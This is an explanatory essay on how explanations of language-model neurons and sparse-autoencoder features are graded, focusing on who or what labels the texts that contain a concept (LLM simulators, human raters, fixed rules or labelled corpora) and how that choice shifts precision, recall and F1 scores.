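# Who decides which texts contain a concept when explanations of neurons are graded

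## How an explanation of a neuron is checked against text

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it produces lists of the network's parts, each with a short description in plain English such as "references to years" or "legal clauses". Researchers hope to use these lists to spot bias or deception in a model, or to find the part that needs editing, so a wrong description can do harm. They therefore grade the descriptions, usually by comparing each one with the texts on which that part of the network is active. Before anyone can check whether a neuron is active on references to years, the texts that refer to years must be identified, and the grade can change with the method used to identify them. Some studies use a fixed rule, while others use human raters or a second language model. Some tests avoid this decision by naming no concept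 at all.

### Units, activations and explanations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers turn each token into long lists of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and the number at that position is its activation. An excerpt of 64 tokens therefore gives 64 activations for each neuron. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

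For many neurons no short description fits. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum:

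x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the space of activations, and each f is a number measuring how strongly that direction is present. The sum has more terms than the layer has neurons (4,096 terms and 512 neurons in the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely), but a penalty during training pushes almost all the f's to zero on any one token. Each f is an SAE feature. Researchers hope that a feature, unlike the neuron with the Korean text, fires on one kind of thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) later trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found fewer than 300 of them active on an average token.

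For grading, neurons and SAE features are the same kind of object. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls both "units", a term it uses for anything in a network that outputs a single number for an input. An explanation is a short text describing the concept a unit fires on. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. This definition assumes there is a fact about whether an input has the characteristic.

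### Explain, simulate, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. They used GPT-4 to write and check explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller OpenAI model.

To explain a neuron, they ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the neuron's activation at each token. They took the excerpts with the highest activations, listed their tokens with a number beside each, and asked GPT-4 for a short description of the pattern. Secondary accounts disagree on the quantities. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which the top five went to GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*,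 report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.

In the next step, simulation, GPT-4 receives only the explanation and a new excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. Given the explanation "four-digit years", it should predict a high activation for "1959" in "Castro took power in Cuba in 1959" and zero for the other tokens. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and around 0 if they are unrelated. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. That is roughly one in 300, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

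The simulator, GPT-4, labels the text itself, without a prepared list of years. When it gives one token a 9 and the next a 0, those numbers determine what counts as a four-digit year, so Oikarinen and colleagues treat its predictions as pseudo-labels for the presence of the concept. If GPT-4 gives "the nineties" a high number and the neuron does not activate there, the explanation's score drops, whether the explanation is wrong or GPT-4 has misapplied it.

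Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations that scored well. Bills and colleagues also tested the scores more directly. They replaced the neuron's real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with the change from holding the neuron at its average. This test took too much compute to run widely, but they found the correlation a reasonable substitute for it.

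The choice of excerpts is a weak point. Neurons tend to fire rarely, and a small random sample may miss a neuron's activity altogether, so the score uses five excerpts with top activations and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can miss errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "year 2000 and 2001". Half the explanation is wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. With p at one in a thousand, the error goes undetected about 199 times in 200.

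### An explanation as a set of strings

Huang and colleagues therefore put strings like "2001" into the test on purpose, and to do that they first had to fix what an explanation means. On the everyday reading, "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to four years, which are abstract things. A language model takes in only strings of characters. So they construe the meaning of an explanation E as a set of strings, its extension, written E. The claim under test is that for every input q in a test set Q,

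a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ E,

where a(q) is the unit's activation on q, or the highest one if q runs over several tokens. A unit that stays silent on "2001" breaks the "if" half of the claim, which Huang and colleagues count as a Type I error. A unit that fires on "pizza" breaks the "only if" half, a Type II error.

E is too large to test in full. It contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and many other descriptions of the same four years. Huang and colleagues add that joining any string in E to a statement that is always true, using "and", produces another string in E, so the set is infinite. They therefore use a finite list, in this case perhaps just the four numerals, and build Q from that list plus some strings outside E, such as "pizza" and "$5.75".

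Whoever lists the texts that count as containing a concept decides how hard the test is. Suppose the explanation is "between 2000 and 2003". A neuron that fires only on the numerals 2000, 2001, 2002 and 2003 gets a perfect score if the list contains only those numerals. If the list also includes "the year before 2001", the same neuron may fail to fire on that phrase, which would count as an error. Listing the numerals also requires a decision, because "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the two end years. Huang and colleagues include them, and note that natural-language explanations often need explaining themselves. When they tested 300 of the best-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues, the explanations fit the neurons much less closely than the correlation scores suggested.

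### Two vectors and a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues put the same idea into a form that covers most of the field. For a set of inputs, which may be texts or images, the activation vector a records the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector c records whether the concept is present in each input, as 1, 0 or something in between. A metric takes the two vectors and returns a score.

The scheme is useful because it separates choices that papers tend to bundle: the metric, the inputs, whether to work token by token or with whole texts, and the source of the concept vector. The labels in that vector can come from a corpus that people annotated beforehand, or from raters who look at the inputs one at a time, in which case an entry of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of them saw the concept. They can also come from a model's predictions, as in the loop of Bills and colleagues. Or researchers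 can ask a model to write new inputs that contain the concept, and count each one as containing it because they asked for it. The metric is calculated the same way in every case, so a reader can't tell from a correlation of 0.6 alone whether the labels came from people or from GPT-4.

Many of the simpler metrics need yes-or-no values for both the concept vector and the activations. The concept vector can be rounded, but someone has to choose a cutoff for the activations. Huang and colleagues count any positive value as firing, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues take a top percentage, which they tune. The choice of cutoff can affect the grade. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied an SAE feature that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 25 per cent of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98 per cent of those where its activation was above 5.

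Six pictures make up the worked example that Oikarinen and colleagues use: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on pets, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The explanation "dog" gives c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), "cat" gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), "pet" gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" gives six ones. Four common metrics all start from the number of inputs on which the unit fires and the concept is present:

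- Precision divides that number by the count of inputs with the concept.
- Recall divides it by the count of inputs on which the unit fires.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as twice that number divided by the sum of the two counts.
- IoU (intersection over union) divides it by the count of inputs with the concept, or a firing unit, or both.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
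|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Explanations that are too narrow, such as "dog" and "cat", get the same perfect precision as "pet", and one that is too broad, such as "animal", still gets perfect recall. Only "pet" gets an F1 or IoU of 1. These two metrics always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Oikarinen and colleagues then deleted and added labels at random to see which metrics' scores would change.

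This assumes that everyone agrees on what a pet is, but some people keep monkeys. If a labeller counts the monkey as a pet, the concept vector for "pet" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The supposedly correct explanation then drops to a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, even though the unit has not changed.

### The same ratios under other names

Some papers use precision and recall with their meanings swapped. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction of what the unit will do, and the figures for the pets unit use the same convention. One can equally well treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which turns precision into recall and recall into precision. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and note that the literature contains both.

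Anthropic's papers use the terms "specificity" and "sensitivity" instead. Bricken and colleagues describe specificity as the context usually being present when the feature is on, which is recall in the pets example. Sensitivity is the feature usually being on when the context is present, which is precision. Feldhus and Kopf call recall "coverage" and precision "purity".

"Specificity" also has a different meaning in medical statistics, where it is the share of cases without the condition that test negative. For rare concepts, the two measures differ greatly. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens and 81 per cent of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fires. Specificity in their sense is therefore 0.81. In the medical sense it is above 0.999, because nearly all tokens are in other scripts and the feature is silent on nearly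 all of those.

### Mention, instance and association

Whatever the metric, the labeller needs to know what it takes for a text to contain a concept, and people use "contain" for at least three different relations. An English sentence about Arabic grammar mentions Arabic. A line of Arabic poetry is an instance of it. An English travel note about Cairo that neither uses nor mentions Arabic is only associated with it, in that a reader might well think of the language.

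Real units differ in whether they fire on instances of a concept, mentions of it, or text associated with it. The Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues fires on instances, meaning text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are essentially all on mentions of the bridge (no text can be an instance of a bridge), while its weaker activations extend by association to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Another of their features fires on errors in computer code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. They also report features that fire on both code with security holes and abstract discussion of security holes, so a single unit can respond to both instances and mentions.

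When a concept describes behaviour, confusing texts that mention the behaviour with texts that show it can make a label set unreliable. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that one can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. If one labeller marked texts that discuss flattery and another marked texts that flatter, their lists would barely overlap.

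Association is the hardest of the three to exclude, because certain words appear wherever a topic does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a candidate "reasoning" feature whose strongest examples come from step-by-step solutions. The feature responds to a fixed vocabulary that such solutions share. The sentence "We label this step Text Acquisition" activates it strongly but contains no reasoning. A labeller who accepted anything associated with reasoning could have marked that sentence as a hit and missed that the feature was responding to vocabulary.

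To illustrate the effect on the numbers, suppose the texts are the line of Arabic poetry, the sentence on Arabic grammar, the travel note about Cairo and a pizza recipe. The unit fires only on the poetry, and the explanation is the single word "Arabic".

| What counts as containing Arabic | Texts labelled yes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Instances and mentions | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
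| Instances, mentions and associated texts | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |

A more careful explanation, such as "text written in Arabic script", would settle the matter before any labelling began. Instructions to the labeller could also settle it, but some broaden the concept instead. The labelling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tells a model to mark a feature as present even where a text lacks the property itself, so long as it "is related to the feature's concept", so the travel note would count. Explanations are often no stricter. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 per cent of the explanations from Bills and colleagues. One of these, "mentions of pizza and related food items", leaves unclear whether the related items are pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both.

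## One audit of 300 explanations, label by label

Huang and colleagues audited only explanations that had already scored well. They drew 300 at random from about 1,700 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. According to OpenAI, a score that high means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, as judged by GPT-4. The audit also covered weaker activations, and texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron. For those the team needed new sentences with new labels. The scores are now dated, because GPT-3.5 did most of the labelling and the network under study is from 2019, but much of the procedure is still in use.

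### Two sets of sentences for each neuron

To find Type I errors, where a neuron doesn't fire on text that fits its explanation, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching examples and write a sentence around each one. The prompt limited examples to one or two words, which allowed "2001" but excluded "the year before 2002". For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5 listed "grateful", "cherish", "vital", "ignore" and "forgive", among others, and listed "crucial" twice. It is debatable whether forgiving is a way of overlooking, but if "forgive" stays on the list and the neuron doesn't fire on it, that counts against the explanation.

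To find Type II errors, where the neuron fires on text outside the extension, the team searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which of them belonged to the extension. In their printed example, the explanation is "color-related words" and the candidates are 20 single words. GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" and rejected the other fifteen, including "phoenix", "hawaii" and "narrow". The prompt gives the words without their sentences, so a "brown" that came from someone's surname would have counted as a colour. The team also asked whether each word is "related to the definition", so words merely associated with it could count. Lenient judgments at this step raise recall because more of the neuron's activity counts as explained.

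GPT-3.5 receives tokens, not letters, and most of its mistakes were on explanations about spelling. The team handled those explanations with regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches against the characters of a string. Explanations based on the form of words had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest. Neurons that respond to spelling may be easier to describe, but regular expressions also produce labels with fewer errors than a language model does, and the two figures can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

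Finally, the team read the sentences and found over 95 per cent valid. They discarded the invalid ones, along with any that fit the explanation on one reading but not on another. The scores therefore cover only clear cases. The paper doesn't report how many sentences were ambiguous or how often the checkers agreed, so it is hard to know how much this matters. Suppose a neuron fires on 20 test strings, of which 10 clearly belong to the extension, 6 clearly don't and 4 could go either way. Recall is 0.63 if the four ambiguous strings are left out, 0.70 if a labeller counts them as part of the extension, and 0.50 if a labeller doesn't.

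### Precision 0.64, recall 0.50

On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the sentences that had the concept label, and 50 per cent of the sentences on which they fired had it. The mean F1 was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the explanations did carry information about their own neurons. The 50 per cent figure, which is the recall, depends partly on how the team mixed GPT-3.5's sentences with text from the corpus, so it does not estimate how much of a neuron's activity in ordinary text the explanation covers.

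The audit counted any activation above zero as firing. A higher cutoff could only have lowered precision, because fewer of the labelled sentences would have been hits. It might have raised recall, if the neurons' activity on unrelated text was mostly weak. Yes-or-no scoring also can't test claims about how strongly a neuron fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment on 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and a false one that swapped the high-activation and medium-activation inputs. None of the yes-or-no scoring rules ranked the correct explanation strictly higher for more than 22 of the features.

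The team also tested whether several neurons together fit an explanation better than one does. They took neurons whose explanations had similar meanings and trained a linear classifier on their activations on labelled sentences. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with sixteen. With random neurons it rose more, from 0.29 to 0.69. The classifier learns the labeller's concept from the labelled sentences, and with sixteen neurons it can do so almost regardless of their explanations.

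### How a false explanation gets a high score

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. The score therefore didn't help pick out the good explanations in this group, where every neuron scored between 0.8 and 1. It may still distinguish a neuron at 0.9 from one at 0.1, because so narrow a range weakens any correlation. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The 10 per cent of descriptions with the best simulation scores were only marginally better than the full sample at telling texts with the concept from texts without it, and their units fired more often on unrelated things.

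Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with their example of the neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Its simulation score can be perfect, because the five random excerpts almost never contain "2001". If the test strings come from the extension instead, half of them contain "2001", the neuron fires on none of those, and precision is 0.50. The scores differ because only the second test includes "2001", not because labellers disagree about whether it belongs to the extension.

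Oikarinen and colleagues measured the same weakness using units from a network trained on photographs of places. They added false labels to a concept, which makes it too broad, like "2000 and 2001". Ordinary correlation fell in over 99 per cent of cases, as it should. Correlation on top-and-random samples fell in 49 per cent of cases for one layer and 51 per cent for another.

Mixing top and random excerpts also lets a simulator earn credit merely for predicting more activity in the top five, because the correlation pools the tokens of all ten excerpts. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on 400 neurons from the same OpenAI release, whose files list the top excerpts first. A rule that ignores the text and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none elsewhere had a mean score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4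 did not see the order of the excerpts, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, so this isn't evidence that GPT-4 took the shortcut. The shortcut is also unlikely to account for scores of 0.8, since a predictor that knew each excerpt's true average activation had a mean score of only 0.288.

### Errors that another labeller might have excused

Huang and colleagues print examples of both kinds of error, a selection of which follows.

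| Explanation | Fires, as predicted | Silent (Type I) | Fires anyway (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" | "Philadelphia is where the Declaration" |
| Four-digit years | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" | "revamp the website" |
| Color-related words | "violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | "she opened her own bakery" |
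| Reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | "the doorknob a twist" |
| Verbs related to movement or running out of something | "run to the store" | "evade capture" | "He loves ice cream" |

Most of these require no judgement from a labeller. Thursday is a day of the week, 2003 has four digits, and magenta is a colour. "Evade" is the most arguable, because a fox that evades capture is usually moving, but the verb means avoiding being caught.

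Antonyms leave more room for the labeller's judgment. The team inspected 100 explanations with Type II errors and found at least six where the neuron fired on the opposite of the concept. One explanation was 'the word "below" and phrases related to it', and the neuron also fired on "above". A labeller who took "related to" literally, as the team invited GPT-3.5 to do in its prompt, could well have accepted "above", and the neuron's response to it would not have counted as an error.

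For another neuron, with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the team ran a cleaner test. They made pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one adjective, such as "negligible impact" and "drastic impact", and the neuron's activations had a similar distribution in both groups. Nobody would call a drastic impact minor, so the explanation is wrong here no matter who labels the sentences. However, some sentences in the "minor" group don't fit the explanation either, such as one about a dinosaur with "a tiny size", which is not a change, an issue or an improvement.

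The days-of-the-week neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days that had no "on" before them. The labels here are fine and the explanation is wrong, though a better one isn't obvious, since the neuron did fire on "every Wednesday evening". In most of the cases the team inspected, the neuron fired on inputs that were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own. A more lenient labeller could have raised recall a little by accepting antonyms as matches, but could not have accepted these unrelated inputs.

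### Swapping activations

A neuron may fire on years without the model using that neuron when it reasons about years. Huang and colleagues test for use with an interchange intervention. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and then rerun the 2023 prompt with the neuron set to that recorded value. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, the output should change to 2001.

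They chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that together cover 27 per cent of all the explanations, and built two such tasks for each. Each task needs at least 30 strings from the extension to fill its template, all of which GPT-2 XL must handle correctly without any swap. They then tried 256 pairs of prompts per task and counted how often the output changed as predicted.

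They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output in this way. So they swapped groups, ranking neurons by the score of their explanation for the concept and taking the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent and so on. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. It worked better than chance for numbers, but still far worse than choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept's tokens.

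Labeling is easier here than in the first part of the audit, because a task needs only clear examples of the concept. But the team also had to decide which explanations were about the same concept. They grouped "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" with "numerical values related to quantity", and one of the number tasks compares years such as 1935 and 1937. A neuron that handles only two-digit numbers could fail that task even if its explanation is correct.

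### What later work kept

Researchers still test explanations by having a model write text from them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) cite the audit for this method in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, where they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate a unit and five that should not. They take the highest activation anywhere in the sentence, whereas the audit measured activation only on the listed word or phrase. They also use no cutoff, and a description passes if the first five sentences have the higher mean. *SAGE* (2025) requires a sentence to reach half the maximum activation in the unit's ten top examples. A sentence whose activation peaks on the listed phrase, at a third of that maximum, would fail in *SAGE* but count as a hit in the audit.

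The test can expose a description that is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database, describes as web development instructions. Texts that a model wrote from that description produced no activation, while texts written from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, produced a lot. Puri and colleagues object that such test sets are often small, with 5 to 20 samples, and that some cover only particular tokens, which works poorly for abstract concepts.

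Four of the audit's five authors also worked on *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that relies more on generated text. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write texts that incorporate a concept, and they treated those texts as containing it. They also added hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense that the concept excludes.

Dropping the ambiguous cases has become a standard step. Puri and colleagues have a model rate how clearly each text expresses a concept as 0, 1 or 2, and they discard every text rated 1. In one of their comparisons, GPT-4o gave 24,766 texts a 1 and only 19,716 a 2. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same ratings and also discards the texts rated 1. Its explanations are in a structured language, a change Huang and colleagues had favoured because they considered ordinary language too vague.

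Researchers still check texts by hand, but more strictly. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed human raters 62 generated texts on which a feature had failed to fire, mixed with real activating texts and unrelated ones, without telling them which was which. The raters called 79 per cent of the failures "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real ones. The audit's Type I errors would have needed this check, which guards against counting a badly written test sentence as a failure of the unit.

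The simulation score is also still used, for example in *NeuronScope* (2026). For the causal part, steering has largely replaced swapping. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise a unit's activation while the model writes, then ask a second model which of three sets of texts matches the description. The labeller now has to find the concept in the model's output, whereas the audit needed only a known right answer.

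The audit also concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong thing to explain, but this has held up less well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a current model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a judge model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Random text seldom contains a near miss like "2001", so a description that is somewhat too broad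 could still do well on that test.

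## The case for fixed rules and labelled corpora

In the 2023 audit, Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label most of the test strings, but used regular expressions for explanations about spelling. Other researchers have built whole tests on rules like these. A rule such as "every character belongs to the Arabic part of Unicode" gives a string the same label every time, whoever runs it. A commercial model used as a judge can change or disappear, and then nobody can reproduce its labels. When a rule gets a string wrong, anyone can read the rule and see why.

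Rules are also cheap to run. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a straightforward simulation of 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. They ran their rule for Arabic over 40 million tokens. A neuron's failure on a rare string like "2001" is far more likely to turn up in 40 million tokens than in ten short excerpts.

### Scoring Arabic, DNA and base64

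Bricken and colleagues wrote rules for four SAE features, which seemed to fire on Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and the signs + and /). Each rule takes a string s and returns

log( P(s | context) / P(s) ),

which is positive when s is more likely in that context than in the training text as a whole.

To get P(s), the team multiplied together the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. For DNA, they modelled a sequence as random letters, with A, T, C and G equally likely, so the string "CAT" has a probability of 1/64. Suppose the token "CAT" makes up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. It is then about 1,560 times as likely under the DNA model as in ordinary text. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 7.4, high enough for "CAT" in a headline about a cat to be labelled as DNA. To avoid this, the team always scored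 at least two tokens together.

For Arabic, the researchers use Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio as P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). They set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s is in an Arabic block of Unicode, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. The score is the natural log of the ratio. Since Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of tokens, an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6, and a string with a single comma scores about −16. Because a feature may also respond to earlier tokens, they score several stretches of text that end at the current token and keep the highest score. They then correlate this score with the feature's activation.

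They also trained a second network on the same data from a different random start and found a matching feature in it for each of the four.

| Feature | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

All four features follow their counterparts more closely than they follow the rules. Some of this gap is unavoidable where the team cut the rule's score at zero, because a yes-or-no label can't track an activation that varies in strength. The rest comes from particular strings, which the team could look up. The Arabic feature doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature does, so the feature is incomplete there. For DNA, the problem is mostly the rule, which rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space and "5'-TCT" because of the punctuation,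 although both are normal ways to write DNA. The base64 rule is too broad because it accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F and have a separate feature in the network.

Bricken and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall in a correlation of 0.38 to their own rule, although the number alone would suggest a poor feature. They could work this out because the rule is a few lines long.

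### Patterns with wildcards

Those four rules took some thought, and nobody could write one by hand for each of a million features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated rules automatically. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. One feature they discuss fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" is too broad for this feature but still gets a high simulation score. Having GPT-4 label enough text to show that the explanation was too broad would have been extremely expensive.

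The Neuron to Graph method replaces the English explanation with a set of short token patterns. It starts from a text on which the feature fires and cuts tokens from the front for as long as the feature keeps at least half its activation. "Please don't stop" might shrink to "don't stop". The method then swaps each remaining token for a blank and, if the feature still fires, puts a wildcard in that position. It repeats this for up to 16 activating texts, then uses another 16 to measure how much of the feature's activity the patterns cover.

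The patterns are both the explanation and the labeller, so no one can dispute what the explanation means, but they can still be bad explanations. Gao and colleagues report one feature with precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.56, and another with 0.06 and 0.05. The second feature may respond to something coherent that these patterns can't express, or it may have no coherent meaning, and we can't tell which from the score.

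### Silence on "short"

Fixed rules work best for spelling, since nobody disputes that "short" starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One feature looked like a detector for words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short". With a vaguer concept, the researchers could have called "short" a borderline case and dropped it, but the label was beyond dispute, so they had to explain why the feature didn't fire.

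They found that another feature fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its component along the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of S information. Switching this feature off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When they first removed the S component from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

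Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and attribute it to SAE training, which penalises active features. Using one feature for both "short" and "starts with S" incurs a smaller penalty than using two. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, which makes it harder to rely on a single feature to detect bias or deception.

Even in this case, the rule determines only part of the measurement. A case counts as absorption only if the second feature has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the S direction and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. The team chose both thresholds by inspecting the data. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter task and counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4.

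### Labels that people made for other purposes

People have already labelled plenty of text for concepts that are more interesting than first letters, though less tidy. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 100 yes-or-no labels. They took languages from European Parliament proceedings, parts of speech from a treebank (a corpus with its grammar marked up), and people's occupations from Wikidata. They wrote regular expressions to label capital letters, digits and mathematical notation. They then searched seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that predict the labels. A labelled dataset can be reused with almost any model, and the people who marked the verbs in a treebank had no stake in whether a particular neuron responded to verbs.

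But ready-made labels often depend on decisions that people using them can't easily see. To label program files by language, Gurnee and colleagues ran a code-recognition package and kept the files it classified with more than 90 per cent confidence, so the labels came from another classifier. For occupations, they searched ordinary text for names from Wikidata. When several people shared a name, they chose the one with the most Wikidata entries, so an article about the computer scientist Michael Jordan would probably be labelled as being about an athlete.

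The texts without the concept matter just as much as the texts with it. Suppose a dataset contains only names, some of politicians and some not. A neuron for politicians and a neuron for anything political would score alike, because the dataset has no political text without a name. If random tokens replace the names of non-politicians, a neuron for people in general would also score well as a politician neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. In raw counts, titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The labels were correct, but a random sample of non-title tokens contains few headings, so the F1 stayed high.

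Gao and colleagues tested their SAEs against 61 labelled datasets, and acknowledge that this assumes a lot about which features are natural for a model to have. A model need not divide verbs the way a treebank does. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that fires on most verbs but not on passive ones, and it would score lower for missing the passives if it were graded against a treebank with only the label "verb".

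### Where keywords go wrong

Keyword rules miss indirect mentions of a concept and catch unrelated uses of the same word. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", a rule that looks for those four numerals would miss years mentioned indirectly and catch the numerals where they aren't years.

| Text | Refers to one of the years | Contains a keyword |
|---|---|---|
| "She moved to Leeds in 2002" | yes | yes |
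| "the year after 1999" | yes | no |
| "two years before Facebook launched" | yes | no |
| "the year before 2000" | no | yes |
| "a 2000-watt heater" | no | yes |

The rule would give an F1 of 0.33 to a unit that fired on exactly the texts that refer to these years, and an F1 of 1 to a unit that only recognised the four numerals. These strings are deliberately awkward, and the rule would do much better on ordinary text. But its mistakes all favour units as crude as the rule itself, which is a serious fault if the aim is to find out whether a model has a concept or just a word list.

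Homonyms cause the same trouble across languages. Gurnee and colleagues mention "die", which can refer to death or dice in English and is a common word for "the" in German. A keyword rule for death that includes "die" would label many German sentences as about death.

A longer rule can fix any one of these errors, for example by excluding numerals before "watt". But a person has to decide whether the film title *2001* refers to a year before any rule can settle it. The DNA rule needed the same kind of decision about spaces, and "starts with L" needed one about case. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for the capital letter and another for the lowercase one. They consider that split unproblematic, but a rule that ignores case would lower both features' scores for being incomplete.

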